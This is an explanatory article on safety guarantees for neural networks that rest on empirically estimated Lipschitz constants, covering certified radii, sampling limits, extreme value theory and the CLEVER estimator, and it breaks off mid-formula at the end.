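# Safety guarantees for neural networks that rest on empirically estimated constants

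## What is a guarantee built on an estimated constant?

A safety guarantee for a neural network is a mathematical statement about how the network behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. Many such guarantees say that if some quantity describing the network is at most L, then nothing unsafe happens within a distance r of a given starting point. The quantity is usually a constant that limits how fast the network's output can change. Engineers can sometimes prove a value for this constant, but often a proof would take too long or give a number too large to be useful, so they evaluate the network at many points and estimate the constant from the results. The theorem that converts the constant into a safe distance is valid either way, but with an estimate, it guarantees safety for a particular network only if the estimate is at least as large as the true constant.

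### Margins and adversarial examples

Image classification is the simplest setting. A classifier takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and computes one score for each class; its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin m is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, give the example of ResNet-56, a standard image network, applied to a picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The top score leads by 10.2. That sounds comfortable, yet a change to the pixels of length about 0.07 brings the lead down to zero. (Length here is Euclidean: the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.)

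*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as a perturbed input that receives a different answer from the original. Attack algorithms search for these examples, and each one they find sets an upper bound on the safe distance around the original input. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is safe, since a better attack might succeed. A guarantee needs a lower bound, which is a distance r within which no perturbation changes the answer, called the certified radius.

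The guarantee concerns stability, not correctness. Brau and colleagues note that if the network has mistaken a dog for a cat, a certificate ensures only that it makes the same mistake for all nearby pictures.

### From a margin to a radius

As the ResNet example shows, a margin means little without the rate at which it can shrink. The Lipschitz constant supplies that rate. For a function g it is the smallest number L such that

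|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The constant is global if the inequality has to hold over all inputs, and local if it has to hold only within a stated region, typically a ball of radius R around the input of interest.

The certificate follows in a few lines. Let x₀ be the original input, c the class the network assigns to it, and j some competing class. Let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the gap between the two scores, and let L_j be the Lipschitz constant of that gap. Now add a perturbation δ:

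1. By the definition of L_j, the gap changes by at most L_j · ‖δ‖.
2. So the new gap satisfies g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L_j · ‖δ‖.
3. The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < g(x₀) / L_j, and class j then still trails class c.
4. The answer is safe against every competitor if ‖δ‖ is below the smallest of these quotients over all j.

With one constant L for all the gaps, the last step reduces to r = m / L. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a result of this type for classifiers with smooth scores and presented it as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. Weng and colleagues use the shorter argument above for their Theorem 3.2. They also extended it to ReLU networks. Each unit in these networks outputs the larger of zero and its input, so the scores have kinks where no gradient exists.

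The gap must stay inside a double cone with its tip at x₀ and sides of slope ±L. The certified radius, m / L, is the distance at which the lower side reaches zero. For a linear classifier, the gap follows that side in the worst direction, so the certificate is exact, as Hein and Andriushchenko show. For a typical deep network, the gap falls more slowly over at least part of the distance, so the true safe distance is larger than m / L.

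A local constant limits the slope only inside the ball of radius R, so the certified radius is the smaller of m / L and R. Widening the ball raises this cap but may include regions where the slope is steeper, which raises L. Suppose m = 2 and the local constant is 4 within distance 0.3 of the input and 10 within distance 1. The small ball certifies a radius of 0.3, because m / L is 0.5 and the cap applies, while the large ball certifies only 0.2. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem therefore uses the R that gives the largest certified radius.

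A global constant tends to give a loose guarantee because it reflects the sharpest change in the classifier's output, however far that change is from the input in question. A good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply at the borders between classes, so the sharpest border determines the constant even for inputs in the flat regions.

### Gradients, and the choice of distance

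For a differentiable function on a convex region (one without holes or dents), L equals the largest gradient norm in the region, which makes it possible to estimate L. The gradient lists how fast g changes as each input coordinate changes. Along the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ, the total change in g is the integral of the dot product of the gradient with δ. By Hölder's inequality, that dot product is at most ‖∇g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where the two norms are "dual", meaning that 1/p + 1/q = 1.

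Duality matters because the norm that applies to the gradient depends on how the perturbation δ is measured. Suppose a function of two inputs has gradient (3, −4) everywhere. If the Euclidean length of δ is at most r, the function can change by at most 5r, where 5 is the Euclidean length of the gradient (p = q = 2). If instead each coordinate may change by up to r separately (p = ∞), the function can change by up to 3r + 4r = 7r, where 7 is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries (q = 1). For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 input values, the two constants can differ by a factor of up to about 55, so one cannot interpret a certified radius without knowing which distance it refers to.

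The constant also has to describe the gap between two scores, not the scores themselves. If two scores both rise at rate 5 in the same direction, their gap does not change, so its constant is 0. Someone who knew only the separate constants would have to allow for the scores moving in opposite directions and use 5 + 5 = 10. Small constants for the individual scores imply a small constant for the gap, as Hein and Andriushchenko point out, but the gap can have a small constant even when the scores have large ones. In their experiments, local constants for the gaps were up to 8 times smaller than the figures obtained from global constants for each score.

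When only a single constant for the whole list of scores is available, the certificate still works but needs a correction. For Euclidean distance, the radius becomes m / (√2 · L). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the general version. Brau and colleagues apply this formula to a network built so that L is at most 1. On the same CIFAR picture, the certified radius is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of roughly 0.34. That margin is thirty times smaller than ResNet's, yet the certified radius is more than three times the distance at which ResNet's answer changed.

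### Two kinds of error

A sound bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the true L throughout the region, so dividing the margin by it always gives a valid radius. An estimated constant is inferred from finitely many evaluations and may be smaller than the true L.

With m = 2 again and a sampled estimate of L = 4, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.5. If the true constant is 10, the theorem supports a radius of only 0.2, and the certificate wrongly covers perturbation sizes between 0.2 and 0.5. An adversarial example need not exist in that range, because the steep part of the function may not lie between the input and the decision boundary. But if the slope is 10 along a straight path from the input to the boundary, the answer flips at 0.2.

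If the true constant is instead 4 and the calculation uses 10, the radius comes out as 0.2 when 0.5 would have been justified. A system that requires a radius of 0.3 will then reject an input it could have accepted, which makes it less useful but not less safe. An overestimate is also easier to notice than an underestimate, because it gives a disappointingly small radius, while an underestimate gives a large one that looks like a good result.

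In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) took an ordinary network for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's real sensitivity stayed essentially the same. But a bug in an existing certifier made it compute far too small a constant for the altered network. The certifier then reported 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust.

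The cause there was a programming error, but sampled constants can be wrong in the same direction. Weng and colleagues estimated radii with CLEVER, which infers local constants from sampled gradients, and compared them with the results of attacks. For Inception-v3, a large image network, the estimated radius exceeded the size of a successful attack on up to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, though usually by a fairly small amount. On two other large networks, this happened on at most 4% of the images. These percentages count only the errors that the attacks exposed, so they are lower limits on the true error rate.

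People accept this risk because the alternatives are poor. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proves that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, which rules out any efficient general method unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that for three layers, even approximating L within a constant factor is NP-hard. Some proved bounds are quick to compute, but they can be enormous. For one network in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), the simplest such bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰, which would turn a margin of 10 into a radius of less than a billionth.

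### Four kinds of claim

The words "guarantee" and "certified" cover statements of quite different strength. It helps to ask what each statement leaves open.

The strongest kind of claim is proved for every input in the stated region and is not probabilistic. Tobler and colleagues' own certifier aims for this. They checked its code with the program verifier Dafny, and it certifies an answer only when a sound bound on L shows that the answer cannot change anywhere within the radius. But computers round numbers, and rounding can shift a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that the network as it actually runs is therefore not a Lipschitz function. A proof about exact arithmetic can yield a false certificate unless it allows for the rounding.

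Other claims are proved with confidence 1 − β over the samples, where β, the confidence failure, is the probability of drawing misleading samples that produce a false statement. The best-known example is randomized smoothing, which replaces the network's answer with the majority answer over many noisy copies of the input. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), each certificate had a probability below 0.001 of being wrong, so the expected number of false certificates among 500 test images is at most 0.5. If the samples were not misleading, the certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including one chosen by an adversary.

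A third kind of claim is proved for all but a fraction ε of inputs. This fraction, the violation level, is the probability that the property fails at an input drawn from a particular distribution. *PROVEN* (2018), for instance, certifies larger perturbations than worst-case analysis does by allowing failure on 0.01% of random perturbations. The paper calls the remaining 99.99% its "confidence", which is easy to confuse with 1 − β. A small β makes it unlikely that the claim is false, whereas ε is part of the claim and permits failures that an adversary can look for. Methods based on sampling often include both, in the form "with confidence 1 − β, the property fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs".

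The last kind of claim is the conditional guarantee, which depends on an unproved constant. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) offers one for the language model GPT-2. Here the "input" is a change to the model's fine-tuned parameters, and safety means keeping perplexity, a measure of the model's prediction error, below a threshold on held-out text. The margin is 16.31. The constant is 0.168, which is an estimate from small test changes multiplied by five for safety. Dividing the margin by the constant would give a radius of about 97, but the paper caps it at 2.53. All 50 perturbations tried inside that radius were safe, and the paper correctly describes its result as "conditional on the estimated Lipschitz constant being a valid upper bound".

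The factor of five protects against an estimate that is up to five times too low. It does not come with a probability that the error stays within that limit, so this guarantee has no β or ε. Adding either would require an argument about how the sampled slopes relate to the steepest slope in the region.

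## Can finitely many samples bound a Lipschitz constant?

L is at least |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖ for every pair of points in the region, and at least the gradient norm at any sampled point. The largest value in a sample is therefore a lower bound on L, and further samples can raise this bound but never lower it. A certificate needs an upper bound, because an underestimate of L makes the certified radius too large.

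Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, measured the shortfall on ReLU networks small enough for a solver to compute L exactly. The networks classify handwritten digits as 1s or 7s from 784-pixel images. Each sampled figure below is the best of five runs on uniformly drawn points.

| Hidden units | Samples | Largest sampled gradient norm | Exact L | Shortfall |
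|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | 77.080 | 77.085 | 0.007% |
| 8 + 8 | 10,000 | 79.02 | 79.25 | 0.3% |
| 20 + 20 | 150,000 | 277.2 | 349.7 | 20.7% |

The number of hidden units probably explains much of the difference. The gradient of a ReLU network depends only on which hidden units are active. Eight units allow at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so a few thousand samples can cover many of the network's gradients. With forty units the limit is about a trillion, though many of these combinations never occur. For the last network, the sampled value would make the radius m / L 26% too large.

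Even the lower bound depends on exact evaluations. If the values come from noisy measurements of a physical system, the values at two neighbouring points can differ through noise alone, and dividing that difference by the small distance between the points can produce an arbitrarily large slope.

### The spike argument

No comparable upper bound exists. Suppose someone has evaluated g at the points x₁, …, xₙ, and let K be any number, however large.

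1. Pick a point z in the region that is not one of the samples, and a radius ρ so small that the ball of radius ρ around z lies inside the region and contains no sample.
2. Let s(x) = A · max(0, ρ − ‖x − z‖). This is a cone-shaped spike of height Aρ, with slope A on its sides and the value zero outside the ball.
3. Add the spike to g. Because s is zero at every sample and in its immediate neighbourhood, g + s has the same values and the same gradients as g at all n points.
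4. Inside the ball, the spike changes at rate A, and g can cancel at most L of that. The Lipschitz constant of g + s is therefore at least A − L, which exceeds K if A is larger than K + L.

For example, suppose g(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 is sampled at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Every observed slope is 1. Adding a spike at 0.55 with height 0.5 and a half-width of 0.01 raises the slope to 51 on the spike's rising side, but every observed slope is still 1.

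A high slope need not be dangerous, since a steep spike can be too short to change the classifier's answer. But the same construction applies to safety, because a downward spike deeper than the margin changes the answer inside the empty ball, and no evaluation outside the ball can detect the change.

A traditional remedy, dating to Strongin in 1973, is to multiply the largest observed slope by a safety factor. The GPT-2 guarantee used a factor of five. No fixed factor is enough for all functions, because K can be arbitrarily many times larger than the largest observed slope.

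Choosing the points at random does not help either. Suppose a procedure computed a number U from n random evaluations, with a guarantee that U ≥ L with probability at least 1 − β for every function. Make the spike so narrow that a single sample hits it with probability p. All n samples then miss it with probability at least 1 − np, in which case the procedure returns the same U for g + s as for g. For the guarantee to hold for g + s, the procedure must therefore return a U above K with probability at least 1 − β − np even when the function is g. Since K can be arbitrarily large and p arbitrarily small, U would have to be infinite with probability at least 1 − β. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states the same conclusion in words, saying that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the constant unless the sample includes every point.

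The argument shows that an upper bound has to draw on something besides the observations, because a spiked function also fits them. It does not show that a given trained network is likely to be such a function, and whether someone could build such a network on purpose is a separate question. It also treats the network as a black box, but anyone who has the weights can compute an upper bound from them, though it may be loose.

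One could instead bound a weaker quantity than L. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021) defines a constant L_α that considers only pairs of points at least α apart. If the output always lies between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, then L_α ≤ 10 without any sampling, because the output can change by at most 1 over a distance of at least 0.1. But adversarial perturbations tend to be short, and for distances below α the paper's bound on the change in the function is L_α · (distance + 2α), which does not shrink to zero as the distance does. With L_α = 10 in this example, the bound is never below 2, twice the largest change possible.

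### Bounding how fast the gradient changes

Steep, narrow spikes become impossible if the gradient itself can change only slowly. Suppose g is differentiable on a convex region, that ‖∇g(x) − ∇g(y)‖ ≤ M · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in it, and that every point of the region lies within a distance h of some sample. Take any point x and its nearest sample. The gradient norms at the two points differ by at most Mh, so the norm at x is at most G + Mh, where G is the largest sampled gradient norm. As this holds for every x,

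L ≤ G + Mh.

This bound is sound. With G = 4, M = 20 and h = 0.05, it gives L ≤ 5, so a margin of 2 certifies a radius of 0.4. Using G alone would give a radius of 0.5.

The gap h depends only on where the samples lie, so one can check it, at least in low dimensions. M is harder to obtain because it is also a Lipschitz constant, that of the gradient, and comparing gradients at sampled points again gives only a lower bound. A limit on how fast the second derivatives change would turn that into an upper bound, but this limit would need justification too. The regress stops only when one of the constants comes from a source other than sampling, such as the network's weights, the physics of the system or a known formula. For example, if g is a polynomial of known degree, all its derivatives of order higher than that degree are zero.

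The regress matters less when the samples are dense, because any error in M is multiplied by h in the bound. If h is 0.001 in the example above, the bound is 4.02, and if M is ten times larger, the bound is 4.2. Someone who can sample that densely may reasonably accept a rough, generous guess for M. The guarantee still depends on that guess, but a moderate error in it barely changes the bound.

ReLU networks have no finite M. The gradient of a single unit, max(0, x), jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and points on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite rate accounts for the change. Networks built from smooth functions such as tanh have a finite M, and an upper bound on it can be computed from their weights, though that bound may be as loose as the simple bounds on L.

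### The cost of dimension

Even when M is known, the samples have to cover the region densely, and the number required grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose that in a 10-dimensional ball, all the steep places lie in a smaller ball with one tenth of the radius. The smaller ball fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the volume. A million uniform samples have about a 10⁻⁴ chance of hitting it, and about 7 billion are needed for an even chance. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, even a smaller ball with 99% of the full radius fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume.

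Covering the domain also takes a very large number of samples. For every point of a 10-dimensional unit cube to be within 0.1 of a sample, there must be at least about 4 billion samples, because each one covers a ball of volume 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Sampling can work much better than this on real networks. The smallest network in the table has 784 inputs, and the estimate from 5,000 samples was within 0.007% of its Lipschitz constant, because the regions of nearly maximal slope were large enough for samples to land in them. But no one can tell from the samples alone whether a network has such large regions.

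Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, worked out how many evaluations any method must use in the worst case. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the result with its constants. Consider all functions on a d-dimensional cube of side a whose second partial derivatives are at most B in absolute value. A method that estimates L to within ε for every one of these functions, in Euclidean distance and from noise-free evaluations, needs at least

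n ≥ (aB / 20ε)ᵈ

of them. For a = 1, B = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 10ᵈ: a hundred evaluations in two dimensions and ten billion in ten.

Huang's proof packs the cube with small, disjoint balls, each large enough to hold a smooth bump whose gradient norm reaches 2ε while its second derivatives stay within B. If a method makes fewer evaluations than there are balls, at least one ball contains no sample point. The zero function and the function with a single bump in that ball then give identical data, although their Lipschitz constants are 0 and 2ε. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least ε for one of the two functions. Choosing the points adaptively makes no difference, because every evaluation returns zero.

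Huang and colleagues also give a method that attains this rate, up to factors that depend on the dimension and can be enormous. It divides the cube into cells, fits a linear regression in each and reports the largest slope. With the constants in the thesis, which Huang did not try to optimise, the ten-dimensional example would need more than 10⁵⁷ evaluations before the method's guarantee applied.

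If B is known, even loosely, Huang turns the estimate into a sound upper bound by adding an allowance proportional to aB / n^(1/d). This is another form of the covering bound, since n^(−1/d) is roughly the gap between samples. Halving the allowance takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, or about a thousand times in ten dimensions. When Huang applied the method to learning an unknown function from noisy data, the corresponding allowance for noise was too conservative to be useful, and the experiments used the plain estimate. This kind of conservatism seems to be why unproved constants are so common.

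Finding L means finding the maximum of the gradient norm, and sampling sparsely where the norm is far below that maximum can reduce the number of evaluations, because a sparse sample is enough there to rule out a peak nearby. For a general Lipschitz function f, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz showed that the number of evaluations needed to find and certify a near-maximum is nearly proportional to the integral of 1 / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ over the region. A function that is further below its maximum over most of the region needs fewer evaluations, but the dimension d stays in the exponent.

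### A theorem for kernelised estimation

Some estimators deliberately report more than the largest observed slope. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, needed a constant for designing safe controllers and considered Strongin's safety factors provably unreliable. Their method computes the slope between every pair of samples and estimates the distribution of these slopes by adding up small smooth humps, one centered on each slope. It reports the largest slope at which the resulting curve is still above a small threshold. Because the humps have width, the estimate can exceed every observed slope. Extreme value methods instead assume a particular shape for the distribution of the largest slopes.

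They prove that among n uniform samples, some pair has a slope of at least (1 − δ)L − C₀δ, except with probability at most 3·exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)). They assume that the function is twice continuously differentiable and that L is attained within the convex hull of the samples, which is the smallest convex region containing them. The proof places two narrow cones on opposite sides of the steepest point, aligned with the gradient there. If each cone contains a sample, the slope between the two samples is close to L. Each cone has a length proportional to δ and a width proportional to δ², so its volume is proportional to δ · (δ²)^(d−1) = δ^(2d−1), which is tiny in high dimensions. For δ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the bound requires n to be about 41/κ in one dimension and 4 × 10¹⁹/κ in ten, and κ also depends on the dimension.

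The theorem limits how far the largest observed slope can fall below L, but it does not show that the number the method reports lies above L. Rearranging the inequality gives L ≤ (largest slope + C₀δ) / (1 − δ), an upper bound that holds with the stated probability. However, C₀ comes from the remainder term in a linear approximation at the steepest point, so it depends on the unknown second derivatives, and bounding those from samples raises the same problem as bounding L.

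The evidence that the method overestimates is experimental. On five test functions, with 100 or 500 points and 100 repetitions each, every estimate exceeded the true constant, often by only a few per cent. All five functions take a single input, which is the easiest case for sampling.

### Consistency and a fixed sample size

Many results in this literature concern consistency, which means that an estimator converges to the true value as the number of samples grows without limit. The largest sampled gradient norm is consistent under mild conditions, because random samples eventually land in every part of the region.

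Nazarov and colleagues proposed a faster way to reach the same limit. Their adaptive method splits the region into parts and draws each new sample from the part with the highest score. A part's score combines the largest gradient norm found there so far with a bonus for having few samples. They argue that the estimate is consistent but leave open how fast it converges. On the network with 20 + 20 hidden units, the method raised the estimate from 277.2 to 290.1, which is still 17% too low.

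A stable estimate is weak evidence of convergence. On the smallest network, the uniform and adaptive methods agreed to five decimals on a value slightly below the exact constant. They also agreed on a network with five hidden layers, where both returned 94.14903 after 100,000 samples. The exact constant for that network is unknown, and the best upper bound in the comparison is 429.07. Nazarov and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the upper bound is loose, but a sampled value far below the exact constant would produce the same gap.

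Consistency means that, for any one function, the estimate is probably close once the sample is large enough, but no single sample size works for all functions. For example, suppose we add to g a spike so narrow that a random sample hits it with probability 10⁻¹². The largest sampled gradient norm is a consistent estimate of the Lipschitz constant both with and without the spike. Yet with a million samples, the estimate is the same in both cases with probability of about 0.999999, and for the spiked function it may be a thousand times too small.

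The property is still worth having because some estimators lack it. Huang discusses a version of Strongin's method that handles noisy data by subtracting an assumed noise bound from every difference. As data accumulate, the estimate grows to infinity if the assumed bound is too small and converges to a value below the true constant if it is too large.

Keslin's result combines consistency with a guarantee at a fixed sample size, but only for a lower bound, despite the word "upper" in the title. The method applies to a simulation with normally distributed noise, measured several times at each of k points. For each candidate constant λ, it tests whether any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ fits the measurements acceptably well. The smallest λ that passes is a lower confidence bound, meaning that with probability at least 1 − α, it does not exceed the true constant. Keslin's lemmas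 show, without giving a rate, that for a bounded number of measurements per point, the probability of rejecting any constant smaller than the true one approaches 1 as k grows.

Keslin adds that raising α makes the bound more likely to overshoot L, so a large α gives an upper bound "in some sense". The theorem doesn't guarantee an upper bound, however. With α = 0.95, it ensures that the bound is at or below L at least 5% of the time, which would still be true if the bound were below L every time.

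At a fixed sample size, the largest sampled gradient norm does support a different claim, that few inputs drawn from the sampling distribution have a larger gradient norm. Scenario optimisation makes this claim exact.

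## How does extreme value theory estimate the constant?

A certificate requires a number that is at least L, but the largest gradient norm in a sample is at most L. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in samples, offers a way to estimate L from these sampled maxima. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a hundred years of river levels. For a network, one records the largest gradient norm in each of many batches of samples, fits a probability distribution to these maxima, and takes the largest value the distribution allows as an estimate of L. By the spike argument, the samples alone cannot determine this value, so the estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Trusting the estimate therefore requires good reasons for assuming that shape.

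### The distribution of a maximum

Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be independent draws from the same distribution, and let F(y) be the probability that a single draw is at most y. The largest draw is at most y exactly when all n draws are, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. As n grows, the largest draw approaches the top of the range, so statisticians shift and rescale it by amounts that depend on n to keep the shape of its distribution visible.

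The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem limits what that shape can be. If the rescaled maximum converges to any distribution other than a single fixed value, the limit belongs to one of three families:

- Gumbel distributions have no upper limit, and their upper tail falls off exponentially. Maxima of normally distributed draws approach this shape.
- Fréchet distributions have no upper limit either, and their upper tail falls off only as a power of y, so very large maxima are fairly common.
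- Reverse Weibull distributions stop at a finite right endpoint.

The theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages, since it narrows down the limit for people who know little about F. A reverse Weibull distribution has the form

G(y) = exp(−((a − y) / b)ᶜ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here a is the endpoint, b sets the scale, and the shape parameter c controls how the probability falls off near a. Maxima cluster near a when c is small, but nearly all of them stay well below it when c is large.

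For example, the largest of n uniform draws between 0 and 1 falls short of 1 by at least t/n with probability (1 − t/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−t) as n grows. This limit is a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 1 and c = 1. More generally, if a draw lands within t of the top of its range with probability proportional to tᶜ for small t, the limit is reverse Weibull with shape c, and its endpoint is the top of the range.

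The local constant L is the least upper bound of the gradient norm in a ball around the input. Because the norm is bounded, the limiting distribution can't belong to the Fréchet family, which arises only from draws without an upper limit. Weng and colleagues reason that the limiting distribution must therefore have a finite endpoint, which leaves the reverse Weibull family. Boundedness makes that family a natural choice but doesn't prove it is the right one, because some bounded quantities have a Gumbel limit. One example is a quantity whose probability of landing within t of its upper bound shrinks like exp(−1/t), which is faster than any power of t.

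### From slopes to gradients

Wood and Zhang (1996) applied this idea to functions of a single input in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*. They computed slopes between pairs of sampled points, fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slopes, and used the upper endpoint of the fitted distribution as their estimate of L.

Weng and colleagues tried the same method on image classifiers, and it failed badly. On a small MNIST network with one hidden layer, it estimated that no change smaller than 8.0 on average could switch the answer to the least likely class, but an attack did so with an average change of 2.6. On another MNIST network, the figures were 52 and 2.3.

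The likely reason is that a slope between two points measures change only along the line joining them. With one input there is only one line, but with 784 inputs a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the typical slope of a linear function along it is about L/√784, or L/28. The chance that the slope along a random direction reaches even L/2 is around 10⁻⁵⁰. The gradient norm avoids this problem because it is the slope in the steepest direction at the sampled point, so only the location of the sample matters.

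### The CLEVER algorithm

CLEVER stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, where "cross" refers to the gap between two class scores. It takes an input x₀, the class c that the network assigns to it and a target class j, and estimates how far x₀ can move before class j overtakes class c. With the settings that Weng and colleagues used throughout, it runs as follows:

1. Form the gap g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), and choose the gradient norm that is dual to the distance in use.
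2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R = 5 around x₀.
3. Compute the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation, and take its norm.
4. Store the largest of the 1,024 norms and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 stored maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a, b and c that make the observed values most probable.
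7. Return g(x₀) / a, or R if that is smaller.

To cover all possible wrong answers, CLEVER repeats this for every class j and returns the smallest result.

The fitted endpoint cannot lie below any of the stored maxima, because the curve would then assign that maximum a probability of zero. The estimate is therefore at least as large as the largest of all 512,000 sampled norms. Any correction is upward, which is the safe direction, but it may still be too small.

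A batch took 2.9 to 8.9 seconds on a graphics card of the time, depending on the network, so the full 500 batches for one image and one target on Inception-v3 would take about 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score, and they suggest doubling the number of batches until the score stops changing. But a stable score is weak evidence that the estimate has reached L, as with the sampling methods in the previous section. A later second-order version of CLEVER applies the same fit to second derivatives.

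### Scores against attacks

CLEVER is meant to give a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Weng and colleagues compared it with two attacks on eleven networks, using up to 500 test images for each MNIST and CIFAR network and 100 for each ImageNet network. Both attacks succeeded on every image. The stronger attack for Euclidean distance was Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer.

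In most settings, the average score was below the average size of the attack, as a lower bound should be. The figures below are averages in the Euclidean norm and use Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Network | Target class | CLEVER score | Attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | random | 0.299 | 0.647 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | random | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| MNIST, convolutional | least likely | 1.257 | 2.377 |
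| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

If a score of 3.312 is correct, no change of length 3.312 or less can produce the target class, so one successful change of length 2.349 shows that the score is too high. The table gives averages, but if the average score exceeds the average attack size over the same images, the score must exceed the attack size on at least one of them.

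The attack also gives a minimum for the error in the estimated constant. If the gap starts at m and a perturbation of length r brings it to zero, the slope along that path averages m/r, so L is at least m/r. When CLEVER's score is larger than r, its estimate of L is therefore too small by a factor of at least the score divided by r. This ratio must have reached about 1.41 on some image for the bounded-ReLU network, and about 2.29 on some image for the CIFAR network in the last row.

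The number of errors found depends on the attack. The 25% figure given earlier for Inception-v3 comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack with least likely targets. The same attack exposed errors on 23% of the images with random targets and 15% with runner-up targets. The weaker attack, whose perturbations were more than three times as large on average, exposed no errors in the same scores.

Many people use a score like this to compare networks, which is a less demanding use than a guarantee. The bounded-ReLU row suggests that the score can mislead even in comparisons. Bounded ReLU is a defence that caps the output of each unit, and it raised the average score for least likely targets from 1.257 to 3.312. Weng and colleagues took such increases as a sign that the defended networks were more resilient. But Carlini and Wagner's attack needed slightly smaller changes on the defended network than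 on the original. One plausible explanation is gradient masking, in which gradients become uninformative while small perturbations still cause misclassification, because a capped unit has zero gradient at its cap.

### Scores against exact constants

An attack reveals an underestimated constant only when the error is large enough that the resulting radius extends past the adversarial example the attack finds. On small networks, researchers can instead compare CLEVER's constant with the exact one. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) does this with an integer-programming solver for networks of 60 to 70 hidden units, and lists CLEVER as a "Heuristic".

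On networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, the largest gradient norm in a random sample was 42% too low on average. CLEVER's estimate was only slightly better, at 37% too low. An estimate 37% below L makes the radius m / L about 59% too large. On networks trained on synthetic data with ten inputs, the random sample was 33% too low and CLEVER was 28% too high. A fixed correction factor large enough for the digit networks would therefore make the radii for the synthetic-data networks needlessly small. For the digit networks, the same comparison includes a proved upper bound that was 39% too high and took about a hundredth of CLEVER's running time.

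CLEVER can also be almost exact. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares it with a method that encloses the true constant in an interval and accounts for rounding. On a small digit classifier, in a ball of radius 0.001, CLEVER's error was less than 0.0001%. This was probably an easy case, because a ReLU network may have the same gradient everywhere in such a small ball. Another test used a network with two inputs and two hidden units, in a tiny region chosen so that the boundaries of both units crossed there and several different gradients occurred close together. CLEVER's estimate in that region was 12.7% too low.

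### Whether the theorem applies

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes a limit as the number of draws per maximum goes to infinity. CLEVER takes each maximum over a batch of 1,024 points, and the theorem gives no bound on the error at that size. Suppose one ten-thousandth of the ball is much steeper than the rest. About 10% of the batches will then contain a steep point, so around 49 of the 500 maxima will come from the steep region and the rest from the gentle one. CLEVER fits a single reverse Weibull curve to this mixture. With batches of a million points, nearly every maximum would come from the steep region, and the distribution of maxima could begin to approach its limiting shape.

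For ReLU networks, there may be no limiting shape at all. The theorem applies only if the rescaled maximum converges to something other than a fixed value, and an appendix by Weng and colleagues contains the material for a counterexample. They show that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of U units and d inputs, the gradient norm takes at most

M = C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

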